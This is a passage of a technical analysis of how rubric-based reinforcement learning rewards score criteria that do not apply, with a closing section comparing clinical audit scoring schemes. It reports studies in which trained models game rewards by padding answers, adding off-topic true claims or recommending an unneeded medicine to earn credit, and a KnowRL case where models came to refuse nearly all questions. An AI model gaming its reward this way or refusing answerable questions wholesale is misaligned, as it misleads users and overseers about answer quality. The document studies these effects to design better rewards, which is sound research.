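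The RLCF experiments also tested selecting pairs by overall gap. On two instruction-following benchmarks, this worked about as well as selecting by single items until the filter discarded the vast majority of pairs. Discarding 90% made the results much worse with either method. This suggests that modest changes in which pairs are kept do little harm, though the comparison varied the filter, not how N/A items were treated.

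An item that is N/A for only one response is a more serious problem for RLCF. If one response recommends a medicine without a dose and the other recommends no medicine, the pass rule gives them 0 and 100 on the dose item. That is the largest possible difference, so the pair would rank among the most informative in the data set because of an item that does not apply to one response. The zero rule gives both responses 0, so the item does not affect the selection.

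The RLCF judge has no N/A option. Its instructions are to return −1 if it is "totally confused" and otherwise a number from 0 to 100. Software that averaged a −1 with the other scores would in effect apply the zero rule. As a safeguard, the checklists include an item with the maximum weight that applies to every response and asks whether the response addresses the request without irrelevant material and suits the context. The developers added it after early models learned to satisfy checklists by writing overviews of a response instead of the response itself.

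### When applicability differs within the group

In another group of four responses to one prompt with ten criteria, four criteria apply to the first two responses and eight to the other two.

| Response | Apply | Met | Pass | Zero | One half | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
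| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

These are the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Response | Pass | Zero | One half | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.51 | −0.39 | +0.23 | +1.18 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −1.43 | −1.61 | −1.52 |
| 3 | −0.90 | +0.65 | +0.23 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +0.30 | +1.17 | +1.15 | +0.51 |

The zero rule makes Response 1 less likely, even though the response meets every criterion that applies to it. Response 3 becomes more likely under the zero and one-half rules and less likely under the other two. The scores still have the form $a + b\,d_i$, but $a$ and $b$ now vary between responses, so neither cancels.

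A careless judge can create this situation even when applicability depends only on the prompt. Suppose that in the earlier group, the judge wrongly fails the best response on one of the six N/A criteria. That response's advantage falls from 1.34 to 1.03 under the drop rule and to 0.90 under the pass rule, where it ties with the response that met only three criteria. Its advantage doesn't change under the zero rule, which counts only successes.

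### Criteria that every response passes or fails

Other criteria can cancel just as N/A criteria do. If every response in a group gets the same verdict on a criterion, the criterion adds the same constant to every reward, and GRPO subtracts it. In RuACT, a criterion is "saturated" when every response satisfies it and "unreachable" when none does. Satisfying a criterion with negative points means avoiding the fault it describes.

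They counted both kinds of criteria while training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions for 200 steps, with eight responses per question. Of 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion for one question at one step, 25.19% were unreachable and 35.69% were saturated. The groups averaged 9.6 criteria, so the advantages in a typical group came from fewer than four. Changing the weights cannot make the other criteria contribute, because each gives all eight responses the same score, and those scores stay equal under any weight.

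Some of these criteria may have been N/A, but RuACT's judge has no N/A option. If none of the eight responses recommends a medicine, the dose criterion will look saturated when the judge passes all eight and unreachable when it fails all eight. The published counts do not separate these cases from ordinary successes and failures.

Another RuACT experiment gives a rough idea of how many saturated criteria could be N/A. A second judge scored responses on a finer scale, from 0 to 1, and found differences between them on 71% of the criteria that the untrained model's responses had all passed. A criterion that applied to none of the responses would probably get the same score each time, so most N/A criteria should be among the other 29%, along with requirements that every response met equally well. This is a loose guide, since a judge forced to score an inapplicable criterion might also pick numbers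 more or less at random.

The distinction matters because RuACT uses these labels to decide how to train the model. For an unreachable criterion, it adds the requirement to the prompt and trains the model toward the response it would give with that guidance. On 100 unreachable cases, stating the criterion in the prompt raised the satisfaction rate from 1.13% to 91.25%. That result is impressive if the model had been forgetting something useful, but when the criterion is about the dose of a medicine that nobody needs, the simplest way to satisfy it is to recommend the medicine.

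RuACT trains on guidance only if a guided response earns a higher total reward than every ordinary response, which should stop harmful guidance. The check may not help here, because a judge that fails answers on the dose criterion for mentioning no medicine will reward the guided response for adding a medicine and its dose.

A false "saturated" label does less damage. RuACT splits a saturated criterion into narrower ones and keeps only those that separate the current responses. If no response recommends a medicine, narrower questions about the dose should mostly get the same verdict on every response too, so the filter discards them. This wastes some judging. Of 93,523 narrower criteria that RuACT tested, 64.10% got the same verdict on all eight responses.

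RuACT raised Qwen3-4B's average on four medical and scientific benchmarks to 59.12%, from 56.52% with GRPO, so treating unreachable criteria as lessons seems to help more than it hurts on these data. Adding an N/A verdict would test whether excluding the inapplicable ones helps further.

### Comparing only the responses that faced a criterion

None of the four rules is neutral in a strict sense when applicability differs between responses. An N/A verdict still raises or lowers a response relative to the rest of its group. A stricter version of neutrality is possible if training computes a separate advantage for each criterion before combining them. Let $z_{ir}$ be response $i$'s score on criterion $r$, and let $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ be the mean and standard deviation over only those responses with a valid verdict. Then

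$$a_{ir} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ir} - \mu_r}{\sigma_r} & \text{if the verdict is valid} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The set of valid verdicts is often called a mask. The response's overall advantage is a weighted sum of its $a_{ir}$ values.

Suppose four of eight responses recommend a medicine, and three of those four state the dose. This table shows the standardized advantage from the dose criterion alone.

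| Responses | Pass | Zero | One half | Valid verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the dose (3) | +0.38 | +1.29 | +1.13 | +0.58 |
| Omit the dose (1) | −2.65 | −0.77 | −1.89 | −1.73 |
| Recommend no medicine (4) | +0.38 | −0.77 | −0.38 | 0 |

In the last column, the four responses that recommend a medicine also average zero, so at the group's current success rate the criterion trains the model to state doses without favoring or discouraging medicines overall. A response that omitted the dose would still have done better without the medicine, while one that stated it would have done worse. The same four responses average −0.38 under the pass rule and +0.77 under the zero rule.

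Filling in each N/A verdict with $\mu_r$, the average over the responses to which the criterion applied, would give the same zero. The drop rule instead fills it in with the response's own average on other criteria. Using $\mu_r$ also removes the need to choose a fixed value, since the average is specific to each criterion and changes as the model improves.

Huang and colleagues use advantages of this kind, but they count a criterion for a group of eight responses only if at least six have valid verdicts, the standard deviation is more than 5% of the score range, and the criterion's reliability rating, fixed before training, is at least 0.8. Every other entry is zero. They limit each advantage to between −5 and 5, but with eight responses a standardized score can't exceed $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, so that limit never takes effect at this step.

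They also do not redistribute the weights of inactive criteria. If two of a capability's four equally weighted criteria become inactive, the other two keep a quarter of the weight each, and the capability's signal shrinks. This prevents a single remaining criterion from carrying half the total score, which can happen when weight is redistributed within a category. A later step rescales the combined advantages for the whole group, which undoes any overall loss of strength, but capabilities with many inactive criteria still count for less than the others.

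Huang and colleagues, however, use "invalid" to mean a judgment that is missing or unusable. They decide before training which capabilities each question involves, but they have no N/A verdict for individual responses. A designer could put N/A verdicts through the same mask, but should probably lower the minimum of six valid verdicts. That minimum makes sense for missing grades, where losing three out of eight suggests a problem with the judge. But four N/A verdicts out of eight are normal for a conditional criterion, and the rule would switch off the dose criterion in the table even though its four valid verdicts are informative. A lower minimum also makes judging errors matter more, because when there are only two valid verdicts and they disagree, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and one error can reverse or erase them.

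Huang and colleagues' method scored 71.92 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, while a simpler baseline that averages the advantages of active criteria scored 69.37. Both use masked, per-criterion advantages, so the gain is not evidence for the mask. The gain also reflects guided sampling and extra credit for weak capabilities, and no experiment isolates the effect of leaving the weights undistributed.

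*PAPO* applies the idea to a whole rubric. It scores the reasoning only of responses whose final answer is correct and standardizes those scores within the correct subset. Responses with wrong answers therefore don't affect the standardized reasoning scores of the correct ones.

### False passes from the judge

Fan and Yoon use the term "vacuous credit" for a judging error in which a judge gives a high score on a criterion although the response completely omits the required information or action. In their example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it on that criterion. Although vacuous credit sounds like the pass rule, no N/A rule should come into play here, because the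 criterion applied and the response failed it.

In one test, a stronger model edited 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that satisfied the criterion and leaving generic statements in place. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the model deleted only generic statements, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11.1 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did.

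Errors like this can cause training to reinforce a response it would otherwise have discouraged. In the first four-response example, the response that met two of the four applicable criteria had an advantage of −0.45. If the judge wrongly passes it on a third, its advantage becomes +0.23. The same criteria apply to every response in that example, so switching between the four rules would not change the effect of the error.

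A deletion test needs more care when the criterion is conditional. If an answer recommends a medicine, deleting only the dose should turn a pass into a failure. But deleting the whole recommendation makes the criterion N/A, so a judge that still passes the answer may be following the pass rule correctly. Fan and Yoon avoid most of this ambiguity by limiting their definition to criteria that require the response to provide specific information or take an action.

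Their remedy could still interfere with N/A criteria. The judge scores whether the response satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and the criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. In an ablation with Qwen3-4B, with one training run per setting, removing these checks and the cap on unsupported claims lowered the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest subset of HealthBench, by 1.22 points. But an answer that recommends no medicine contains no dose, so its content score on the dose criterion is 0 and the criterion earns 0. The checks are meant to catch false passes, but unless the judge first decides whether a criterion applies, they also apply the zero rule to N/A criteria.

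## When the scoring rule favors short or long responses

A model can change its rubric score by changing what it writes about. Mentioning a topic that makes another criterion apply can increase or reduce the score, depending on how likely the answer is to meet that criterion and how an N/A verdict would have been scored.

### The break-even rule

Take a rubric of $N$ equally weighted criteria and a response that meets $m$ of the $n$ that apply. Suppose added content makes one more criterion applicable, and the response meets it with probability $q$. If an N/A criterion earns a fixed value $v$, it contributed $v/N$ before the addition and contributes $q/N$ on average afterward. The expected change is

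$$\Delta_v = \frac{q - v}{N}$$

Under the drop rule, the expected change is

$$\Delta_{\text{drop}} = \frac{m+q}{n+1} - \frac{m}{n} = \frac{q - m/n}{n+1}$$

In both cases, adding content raises the expected score only if $q$ is higher than the value given to N/A. That value is 1 under the pass rule, so adding content never helps, and 0 under the zero rule, so any chance of success helps. It is one half under the one-half rule and the response's current average under the drop rule. Unequal weights change the size of the gain but not these thresholds.

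For example, suppose a rubric has five conditional criteria, each about a different optional topic. The model would meet them with probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. It covers the topics in order, starting with the one it is most likely to get right. These are the expected scores.

| Topics covered | Pass | Zero | One half | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **1.00** | 0.00 | 0.50 | undefined |
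| 1 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | **0.95** |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.65 | **0.75** | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.71 | **0.71** | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The highest-scoring answer covers no topics under the pass rule, one under the drop rule, four under the one-half rule and all five under the zero rule.

Most rubrics also have criteria that apply to every response, and these make the drop rule's effect less extreme. If the same response also meets four of five such criteria, its average starts at 0.80. Covering the surest topic raises the expected score to 0.825, and adding a second topic raises it to 0.836. A third lowers it to 0.831, so the best answer now covers two topics.

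The drop rule's threshold also rises with the model's average score during training. A model that averages 0.60 raises its score by covering a topic it gets right 75% of the time, but covering that topic lowers its score once its average reaches 0.80. The same rule could therefore lengthen answers early in training and shorten them later.

These thresholds concern the number of applicable criteria. They translate into a preference for shorter or longer responses only if making more criteria apply takes more words. That is usually the case when a criterion applies because the response covers a topic, and less often when it applies because of a formatting choice.

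Prompt-level N/A creates no such incentive, because the prompt alone determines whether the criterion applies. This assumes the judge always marks the criterion N/A. If the judge can answer only yes or no, an irrelevant criterion rewards responses for including irrelevant content.

### Luck and small applicable sets

The break-even rule compares average scores and does not account for chance variation. If responses meet each applicable criterion 80% of the time, 64% of those with two applicable criteria get a perfect drop score, compared with only 11% of those with ten.

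The effect depends on the training method. Both kinds of response average 0.80, so over many samples GRPO should favor neither. A method that keeps only the best-scoring sample favors responses with fewer applicable criteria. Suppose four of eight samples have two applicable criteria and the other four have ten. At least one of the two-criterion responses gets a perfect score 98% of the time, compared with 37% for the ten-criterion responses.

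Small applicable sets also produce most of the very low scores. A response with two applicable criteria scores 0.5 or less 36% of the time, compared with 3% for a response with ten. A method that pairs the best sample with the worst will therefore often pair two responses with small sets, which removes some of the bias.

### Factual precision counts only the claims made

The closest measured analogue to training with the drop rule comes from work on factual accuracy. Factual precision is the share of a response's claims that are true. Its denominator excludes claims the response could have made but didn't, just as the drop rule excludes N/A criteria.

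Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give more accurate long answers. An automatic checker, VeriScore, splits each answer into claims and compares them with web search results. If it finds $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to a reference model's}]$$

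The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The extra 1 in the precision term has the same effect as adding one failed claim to every answer. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.50 on this term, while one with 50 true claims scores 0.98. The extra 1 therefore strongly discourages one-line answers but makes little difference beyond a few dozen claims.

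Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone led the model to give much shorter, less detailed answers. Their ablation shows a milder effect. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
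| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With precision alone, the total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, but the number of supported claims rose. The low win rate suggests that the model took a different shortcut by adding true statements that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

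The break-even rule predicts both changes. A claim that is less likely to be true than the answer's average is worth deleting, and a nearly certain claim is worth adding even if it is off topic. A rubric leaves less room for padding because its list of criteria is fixed. But a conditional criterion that is very easy to meet could still reward padding, such as mentioning a well-known medicine just to state its dose.

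The paper's main model was trained with $\lambda$ set to 0, which removes the detail term and leaves the other two. Its precision is 23.1 points higher than the original model's, and it makes 23% more supported claims. Training therefore increased detail without the detail term, at least on prompts that call for long answers.

The clearest loss of detail came before reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. Selecting short answers that were precise by chance would have this effect, although the fine-tuning also taught the model a new format with long reasoning, which may have contributed. Reinforcement learning then raised the count to 29.0, and answers grew longer early in that stage.

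### A reproduction with smaller gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated this training on a much smaller scale in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They ran 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their first run also left out the relevance term, so the reward covered only precision and correct formatting.

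| | Original study | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, biographies | 25.9 → 47.1 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| Precision, Alpaca-Fact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 64.7 |
| Supported claims, biographies | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Supported claims, Alpaca-Fact | 30.7 → 36.9 | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The drop rule's incentive would produce a small gain in precision with less detail, but most of the loss of detail here came from fine-tuning on the original study's best-of-ten answers. Amatya and colleagues scored the model after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, when supported claims had already fallen from 12.0 to 10.3 on biographies and from 19.8 to 17.1 on Alpaca-Fact, a set of fact-seeking instructions. A second run that included the relevance term ended at 10.1 and 17.6. The reward barely rose during the 400 steps, so this experiment can't show what longer training on precision would do.

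In the same reproduction, KnowRL, a method for short factual questions, fits the fixed-value rule almost exactly. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, an attempt scores $3p - 1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below 2/3. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 gives unanswered questions a fixed value of $v = 2/3$.

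In four of the five KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions, and its responses shrank from 344 to 89 tokens. In the fifth, which combined a supervised warm-up with a lower learning rate, it refused only about 0.2%. The threshold indicates whether the reward favors refusing or answering, but the starting model and the learning rate affect whether the model learns the favored behavior.

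The released KnowRL model also shows how the drop rule can mislead in evaluation. Its accuracy on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, rose from 2.00% to 5.71% when refusals were left out of the denominator. But refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

Responses with no claims to check can distort the comparison even more, because their precision has a denominator of zero. Training with another method, FAITH, led the model to give one-word answers, most of which contained no claims. Its precision on Alpaca-Fact is 0.101 if answers without claims score 0 and 0.781 if they are excluded. No other model in that comparison scored above 0.624, so the choice of convention moves FAITH from last place to first.

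### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

Ordinary rubric rewards keep every criterion in the denominator. If the judge fails an answer for leaving something out, the break-even value for adding it is 0, the same as under the zero rule.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) studied training with rewards of this kind and sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%.

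When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical prompts with a fairly accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B, its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

They also compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training. Length correlated at +0.53 with success on presence criteria and at about zero with success on avoidance criteria. This fits the break-even rule, but it doesn't prove that the rubric caused the growth, since they didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric.

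The extra length did not make the answers better overall. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness and 0.9 lower for factual correctness.

Responses grew even more with a less accurate judge. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, medical responses became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B. In the break-even rule, $q$ is the probability that the judge passes the new content, whether or not it meets the criterion. GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of medical criteria in an earlier check, about twice the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, so loosely relevant additions probably raised the reward more often.

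Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the trained model on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight rewards presence. Responses there grew to only 1.7 times their original length. The smaller increase doesn't show that a more balanced rubric limits growth, because they used the same trained model and changed only the test prompts.

To measure how adding content changes an additive rubric reward, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases before any training and recomputed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on this reward made answers four times as long.

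### Rubric training that shortened answers

Rubric rewards do not always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench into 29 reusable criteria. A language model rates how relevant each criterion is to the prompt, and the reward is the average score on the relevant ones, about 11.5 per prompt. This is effectively the drop rule with applicability decided from the prompt alone, so the model being trained has no incentive to change how many criteria apply.

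After training, final answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683 for the original model. Training on the physicians' own rubrics also shortened them, to 425 tokens.

The difference from the growth that Mahmoud and colleagues found can't be attributed to the scoring rule, because one of the 29 criteria penalizes long, redundant or verbose responses. The training prompts also came from health data tasks, such as rewriting a clinician's notes in a standard format, where additions are often mistakes.

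Selecting criteria by prompt works only when the prompt shows whether a criterion applies. Another criterion in the set asks for alternative medication and dosage if the patient has abnormal organ function, which the selector can usually determine from the conversation. But one that begins "Whenever the answer recommends labs, vitals, imaging or diagnoses" can't be selected this way, because whether it applies depends on the answer. If the judge fails answers that recommend none of these, the reward encourages the model to recommend a test.

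Selection matters for prompt-level criteria too, because the judge has no N/A option. The set includes a criterion that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which makes no sense for most prompts. With all 29 criteria active, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.051 on the health data tasks, compared with 0.345 with selection. Yang and colleagues also put the criteria in the model's instructions, so this gap reflects both confusing instructions and a noisy reward.

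### Length as a stand-in for completeness

A positive correlation between length and score doesn't prove that the judge rewards length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 exam questions and graded all the answers against official scoring guides. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median correlations between +0.60 and +0.74 depending on the judge.

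That pattern disappears in comparisons between whole sets of answers. The three configurations of Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers 2.3 times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, but the two groups averaged almost the same score, 0.868 and 0.875. Lin concludes that within a question, an answer that covers more of the rubric tends to be both longer and better, but a wordier style does not raise a model's score.

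The study used no human graders. It also trained no models on the scores, so it can't show what happens when a model learns to maximize them. But it suggests that answers get longer during rubric training mainly because the criteria call for more content.

None of these six studies changed the rule for N/A criteria while keeping everything else the same. They support parts of the break-even argument, but the size of the effect in rubric training is unknown.

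### Plotting applicable criteria against length

To look for the effect, a developer can have the model answer a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals during training. The developer records the length of each answer and the number of criteria that apply to it, then plots one against the other to see whether they change together.

| Applicable criteria | Length | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
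| Fewer | Shorter | The model leaves out content that it might get wrong, which the pass and drop rules can reward |
| More | Longer | The model adds content to earn credit, which the zero rule rewards |
| No change | Longer | The growth has another cause, such as padding or more complete answers to the same criteria |
| Fewer | No change or longer | The model replaces content that the rubric covers with content that it does not |

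The comparison should be made within prompts, by subtracting each prompt's average from its values. Mahmoud and colleagues found that incorrect claims tended to rise with rubric success on the same prompt. Pooling all prompts hid this link because hard prompts had both lower rubric scores and more errors.

Checking which criteria stop applying is more informative than counting them. If the model is avoiding content it might get wrong, the conditional criteria it used to fail most often should stop applying first. If easy and hard criteria stop applying at the same rate, the model may just be writing more concisely.

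If the training judge has no N/A option, a second judge can label the saved answers later. It is best to keep that judge's model and instructions the same for every checkpoint, since a change in either could look like a change in the answers.

Before training, a developer who has stored verdicts for several responses to each prompt can compute the correlation between the number of applicable criteria and the score under each rule. A clearly negative correlation means training will start by favoring responses to which fewer criteria apply. Editing a few answers, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tests the incentive more directly. For example, the developer can add a medicine to a good answer without giving its dose, then add the dose, and compare the scores of all three versions.

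### Choosing a remedy

A detail term lowers how likely a new claim must be to be true for it to raise the expected reward. For an answer with 29 supported claims out of 40, close to the average for the main model that Chen and colleagues trained, that probability must be at least 0.71 without a detail term. The threshold falls to 0.70 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 0.62 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

But a detail term can also reward padding. Adding it to precision alone lowered the win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%, so it needs a relevance check. Even with that check, the larger weight lowered the win rate to 45.7%. The rubric equivalent would be a small bonus for the number of criteria met, where padding should be less of a problem if every criterion suits the prompt.

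The designer can also keep required content in a fixed denominator by writing unconditional criteria for whatever every good answer needs and using the drop rule only for the other criteria. An answer to the sore-throat question would then lose points for not discussing treatment.

This also limits how much a response can gain by avoiding conditions. If conditional criteria carry 20% of the total weight, a response can raise its score by at most 0.20 by not triggering the ones it would fail. If they carry 80%, it can gain up to 0.80.

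However, each required item encourages the model to write more, as in the presence-heavy rubrics. The list of required items should therefore be short and come with criteria for errors and irrelevant material. Listing required items still seems the best place to start, because it makes the designer decide what an answer may leave out.

Comparing only responses of similar length is a weaker remedy. Chen and colleagues built preference training pairs in which the two answers were within about 10% of each other in length. The resulting model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, up from 17.5 after fine-tuning, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They did not report results without length matching, so the effect of matching is unclear.

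Lowering the length limit did not fix the quality problem in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* either. Halving the maximum response length made answers 42% shorter, but they scored 27.1 on physician-written criteria held out of training, compared with 26.0 under the original limit and 54.1 before training. Grouping the same training criteria so that a response earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group raised the score to 34.9.

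Grouping needs its own N/A rule. If a response meets three criteria in a group of four and the fourth is N/A, the zero rule removes the credit for the whole group. The response could recover that credit only by making the fourth criterion apply and meeting it, so the incentive to add content is much stronger than in an ordinary sum. The pass and drop rules both preserve the group's credit.

Length matching also doesn't control for the number of applicable criteria, which is what the N/A rule acts on. One 200-word answer can have two applicable criteria and another can have nine. Matching on that number would be more precise, but it would discard many comparisons between answers that recommend a medicine and answers that don't.

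Standardizing each criterion over only the responses to which it applies keeps those comparisons. The break-even value becomes the group's success rate on that criterion, so a response gains by raising a topic only if it handles the topic better than average among the responses that raised it. This still discourages a model from attempting topics on which it falls below that rate, so required content needs unconditional criteria here too.

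## How clinical audits score items that do not apply

Clinical audits check how often hospitals and doctors give the care that guidelines recommend. Much of that care suits only some patients, so audit designers also have to decide how to score N/A items. In one British scheme, that decision affected doctors' pay, and economists could study how the doctors responded.

### A stroke audit that drops items

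SSNAP, the Sentinel Stroke National Audit Programme, scores UK stroke teams in seven domains. Since late 2024, each indicator in a domain has received a score from 0 to 100, and the domain score is the average across the indicators that apply to the team, which is the drop rule with equal weights.

The reperfusion domain covers treatments that restore blood flow to the brain, including thrombolysis (drugs that dissolve clots) and thrombectomy (removal of the clot through an artery). The domain has seven indicators, but one applies only to hospitals that send patients elsewhere for thrombectomy and another only to hospitals that perform it. A referring hospital is therefore scored on six. If its six scores add up to 480, its domain score is 480/6 = 80, which is level B. If the seventh indicator counted as zero, the score would be 480/7 = 68.6, which is level C. SSNAP converts each domain's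 level to points and averages the points over the domains that apply.

In SSNAP, applicability depends mainly on the type of team. A team that does not routinely admit new stroke patients gets no team score for how quickly it scans them. But if it directly admits at least 20 patients in a quarter, it is scored on the same indicators as an admitting team. SSNAP publishes no results for a group of fewer than 20 patients, so a team can't earn a top score from a few cases.

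The audit also scores each team's record-keeping and reduces the final result if the records are poor. One component checks whether staff fully recorded stroke severity 24 hours after thrombolysis or thrombectomy. According to an earlier SSNAP page, this component does not apply to a team that gave nobody either treatment, and the other weights increase to compensate. The table applies that rule to the current SSNAP weights, with invented scores.

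| Component | Normal weight | Weight without the 24-hour check | Team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity on arrival | 15% | 16.7% | 90 |
| Severity at 24 hours | 10% | – | N/A |
| Transfers | 20% | 22.2% | 85 |
| Data entry | 20% | 22.2% | 90 |
| First 72 hours | 15% | 16.7% | 80 |
| After 72 hours | 20% | 22.2% | 85 |

The five remaining components contribute 77.5 of a possible 90 points, so the team scores 77.5/0.9 = 86.1 under the drop rule, compared with 77.5 under the zero rule. A team with a record-keeping score in the 80s keeps 95% of its score for care, while one in the 70s keeps 90%. If the team scored 75 for care and no other adjustment applied, it would finish with 71.3 under the drop rule and 67.5 under the zero rule. The zero rule would lower the team from level B to level C because of missing records that it never needed to keep.

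Dropping items that do not apply could reward a team for avoiding a treatment it performs badly. A median time of 95 minutes from arrival to thrombolysis earns only 30 points, and a team that never gave thrombolysis would have no median to score. But three other indicators in the domain measure how many patients receive it, and the team's scores on those would fall to zero.

The main indicator of the three has no N/A cases. SSNAP counts every stroke patient in its denominator, whatever the reason for not giving the drug. It then multiplies the percentage treated by five and caps the result at 100, so a team gets full marks for treating 20% of its patients. Nobody has to decide which patients were unsuitable, because the low target already allows for them. A common target can be unfair to a hospital with unusual patients, but another indicator compares each hospital with a target set for that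 site.

### Hospitals that report fewer measures

When inapplicable items are dropped, scores are comparable only if the remaining items are about equally demanding. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) describes a case where this is doubtful. The US government's star ratings use the same method for general and specialty hospitals, although some measures, such as those for heart surgery, don't apply to hospitals that don't perform it. In 2015, 87% of specialty hospitals received four or five stars, compared with 28% of all hospitals.

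The ratings average whatever measures a hospital has, and hospitals that report on more areas tend to get lower ratings. Specialty hospitals may be better, but Barclay and colleagues could not tell how much of this pattern reflects real differences in quality. They also point out that the method treats a measure that does not apply to a hospital the same as one the hospital failed to report.

One US patient-safety score in Barclay and colleagues' comparison effectively fills in a missing measure with an average value. This resembles giving an N/A criterion the average score of the responses it applied to. The researchers list this among the methods that can introduce bias. If the hospitals that omit a measure are mostly those that would have done badly on it, using an average value makes their scores too high.

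### A questionnaire with no N/A option

AGREE II is a questionnaire for assessing the quality of clinical guidelines. Appraisers rate 23 items from 1 to 7, and each domain score shows where their total falls between the lowest and highest possible totals:

$$\text{domain score} = \frac{\text{total} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The AGREE II scale has no N/A option, although some items do not suit every guideline. For example, AGREE Trust's *Other considerations when applying the AGREE II* notes that a guideline with a narrow scope may not cover the full range of treatments needed for item 16. Appraisers may skip such an item, though the Trust discourages this, or rate it 1 for "absence of information" and explain why. They should choose between these options in advance and describe their choice explicitly. If they skip items, they must adjust the score calculation.

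Item 16 belongs to a domain with three items. Suppose one appraiser rates the other two items 6 and considers item 16 N/A.

| Treatment of item 16 | Total | Possible range | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, with the range adjusted | 12 | 2 to 14 | 10/12 = 83% |
| Rated 1 | 13 | 3 to 21 | 10/18 = 56% |
| Skipped, with the range left alone | 12 | 3 to 21 | 9/18 = 50% |

Skipping the item and adjusting the range is the drop rule. Rating it 1 is the zero rule, because 1 is the bottom of the scale. The last row mistakenly counts the item as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which produces a lower score than the worst possible rating. A rubric with marks from 1 to 10, like DEER's, would have the same problem if the software stored N/A as 0.

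Choosing in advance matters partly because several people usually appraise each guideline. The AGREE Trust's *AGREE II FAQ* recommends at least two appraisers and preferably four. If two appraisers agree on every other item, but one skips item 16 and the other rates it 1, their ratings total 25 out of a possible range of 5 to 35, so the domain scores 67%. Appraisers who decide after seeing the ratings could also pick whichever score they prefer.

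A low rating with an explanation works reasonably well for people who read both, but it would not work for a rubric reward, because the training algorithm uses only the number.

### Exclusions and exceptions

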